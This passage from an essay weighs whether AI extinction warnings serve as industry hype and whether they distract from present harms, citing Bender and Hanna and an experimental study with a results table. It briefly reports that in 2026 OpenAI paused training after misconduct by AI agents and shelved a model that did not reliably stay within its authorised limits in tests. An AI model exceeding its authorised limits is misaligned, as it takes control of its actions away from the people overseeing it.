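In *The AI Con* (2025), which Johnson quotes in his Religion News Service article, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that people who predict extinction are mostly promoting AI. They accept that some people who sign public statements about AI risk are sincere, but think that for others the danger is "a splashy way to hype their power". This hype, they say, attracts investment for Musk and Altman and grants for people such as Malo Bourgon, who runs Yudkowsky's institute.

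Adam Becker, a science writer, thinks that people who sincerely warn about AI serve the same interests as those who promise that it will solve everything. Johnson agrees, and compares AI warnings with anti-war films, which François Truffaut thought ended up glorifying war. Johnson's best example is a Super Bowl advertisement in which Amazon evidently expected to sell its assistant, Alexa+, by showing the actor Chris Hemsworth imagining several ways it could kill him.

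Some evidence for this comes from the industry. *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (Farrell, 2025), a review of Becker's *More Everything Forever*, mentions that Altman thinks Yudkowsky deserves a Nobel Prize. Altman explained on Twitter in 2023 that Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone else to speed up the arrival of human-level AI, by getting many people interested in it and helping DeepMind find funding. By then, Yudkowsky had wanted the opposite for many years.

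But a warning can be true even if a company profits from it. British aircraft makers gained orders in the 1930s from accurate warnings that Germany was rearming. The charge about motives also fits some people much better than others. Coxon gave up shares in Anthropic to speak out, and Yudkowsky wants governments to shut down the industry his warnings are said to promote. An editorial in *Nature* said that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation. Price replied that people who dislike a message often attack the character of those who bring it, and that decision-makers should ignore such attacks unless they affect the credibility of the advice.

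OpenAI's pauses in 2026 partly test whether AI developers talk about danger only to sell AI. Axios reported in August that the company had paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. In September, the Associated Press reported a pause in training its latest models, and Reuters reported that it had shelved the release of a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests. A company that used danger purely as advertising would have little reason to hold back products it could sell. However, these pauses followed misconduct by AI agents and did not depend on any argument about extinction. They were also limited, and a company might gain prestige by having a model it considers too dangerous to release. The pauses therefore count against the claim that all the talk is marketing, but they do not show whether the warnings have slowed the industry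 or helped it overall.

### Whether doom talk distracts from present harms

Bender and Hanna want people to ignore predictions of both utopia and apocalypse and focus on what AI is already doing to jobs, the environment and public information. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee took a similar view. The committee thought apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, though it did not rule out a catastrophe.

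Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on the public. Their three online experiments in 2024 had 10,800 participants, all American except for 1,500 British people. Some read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely it was to do it within ten years, and how much it would matter.

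The table gives the effect of reading about extinction.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause a catastrophe | Up 0.28 on a 5-point scale | No rating | Up 0.25 on a 5-point scale |
| AI's ability to cause present harms | Up 0.18 on a 5-point scale | No rating | Up 0.12 on a 5-point scale, not significant after correction |
| Impact of present harms | No rating | Down 0.42 on a 10-point scale, borderline after correction | Up 0.11 on a 10-point scale, not significant |
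| Likelihood of present harms | No rating | Up 0.36 on a 10-point scale, not significant after correction | Up 0.07 on a 10-point scale, not significant |

The correction allows for the number of hypotheses tested, since a few of the 69 registered in advance would otherwise look significant by luck. Only the fall of 0.42 in Study 2 supports the idea of distraction. It did not reappear in Study 3, which was larger and in which each person answered questions about every outcome, rather than one picked at random from each category as in Study 2. People in every group also thought present harms more likely than catastrophes.

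*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* takes the finding as a reason to presume that claims of distraction are false. It notes that Hoes called the warnings "sci-fi doom", so she was hardly trying to defend them. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concluded more cautiously that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones. The participants read five headlines in one sitting, so the experiments can't show what years of such coverage would do.

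*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the result also leaves open how the warnings affect political agendas, funding and regulators' attention. People can become more worried about extinction and biased hiring software at the same time, but ministers have limited time to divide between the two. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has rules for both hiring software and the largest general models, which suggests that legislators can deal with both. To find out whether that is typical, researchers could compare how much money, staff and parliamentary time governments gave to present harms before and after extinction warnings became prominent in 2023.

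Extinction warnings may not hold people's attention long enough to distract them much from other issues. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such warnings have not produced lasting public mobilisation, because people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth and can't connect the danger with their own lives. They find that concern rises more when messages are about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health. If they are right, campaigners who want a halt have a practical reason to talk about present harms too.
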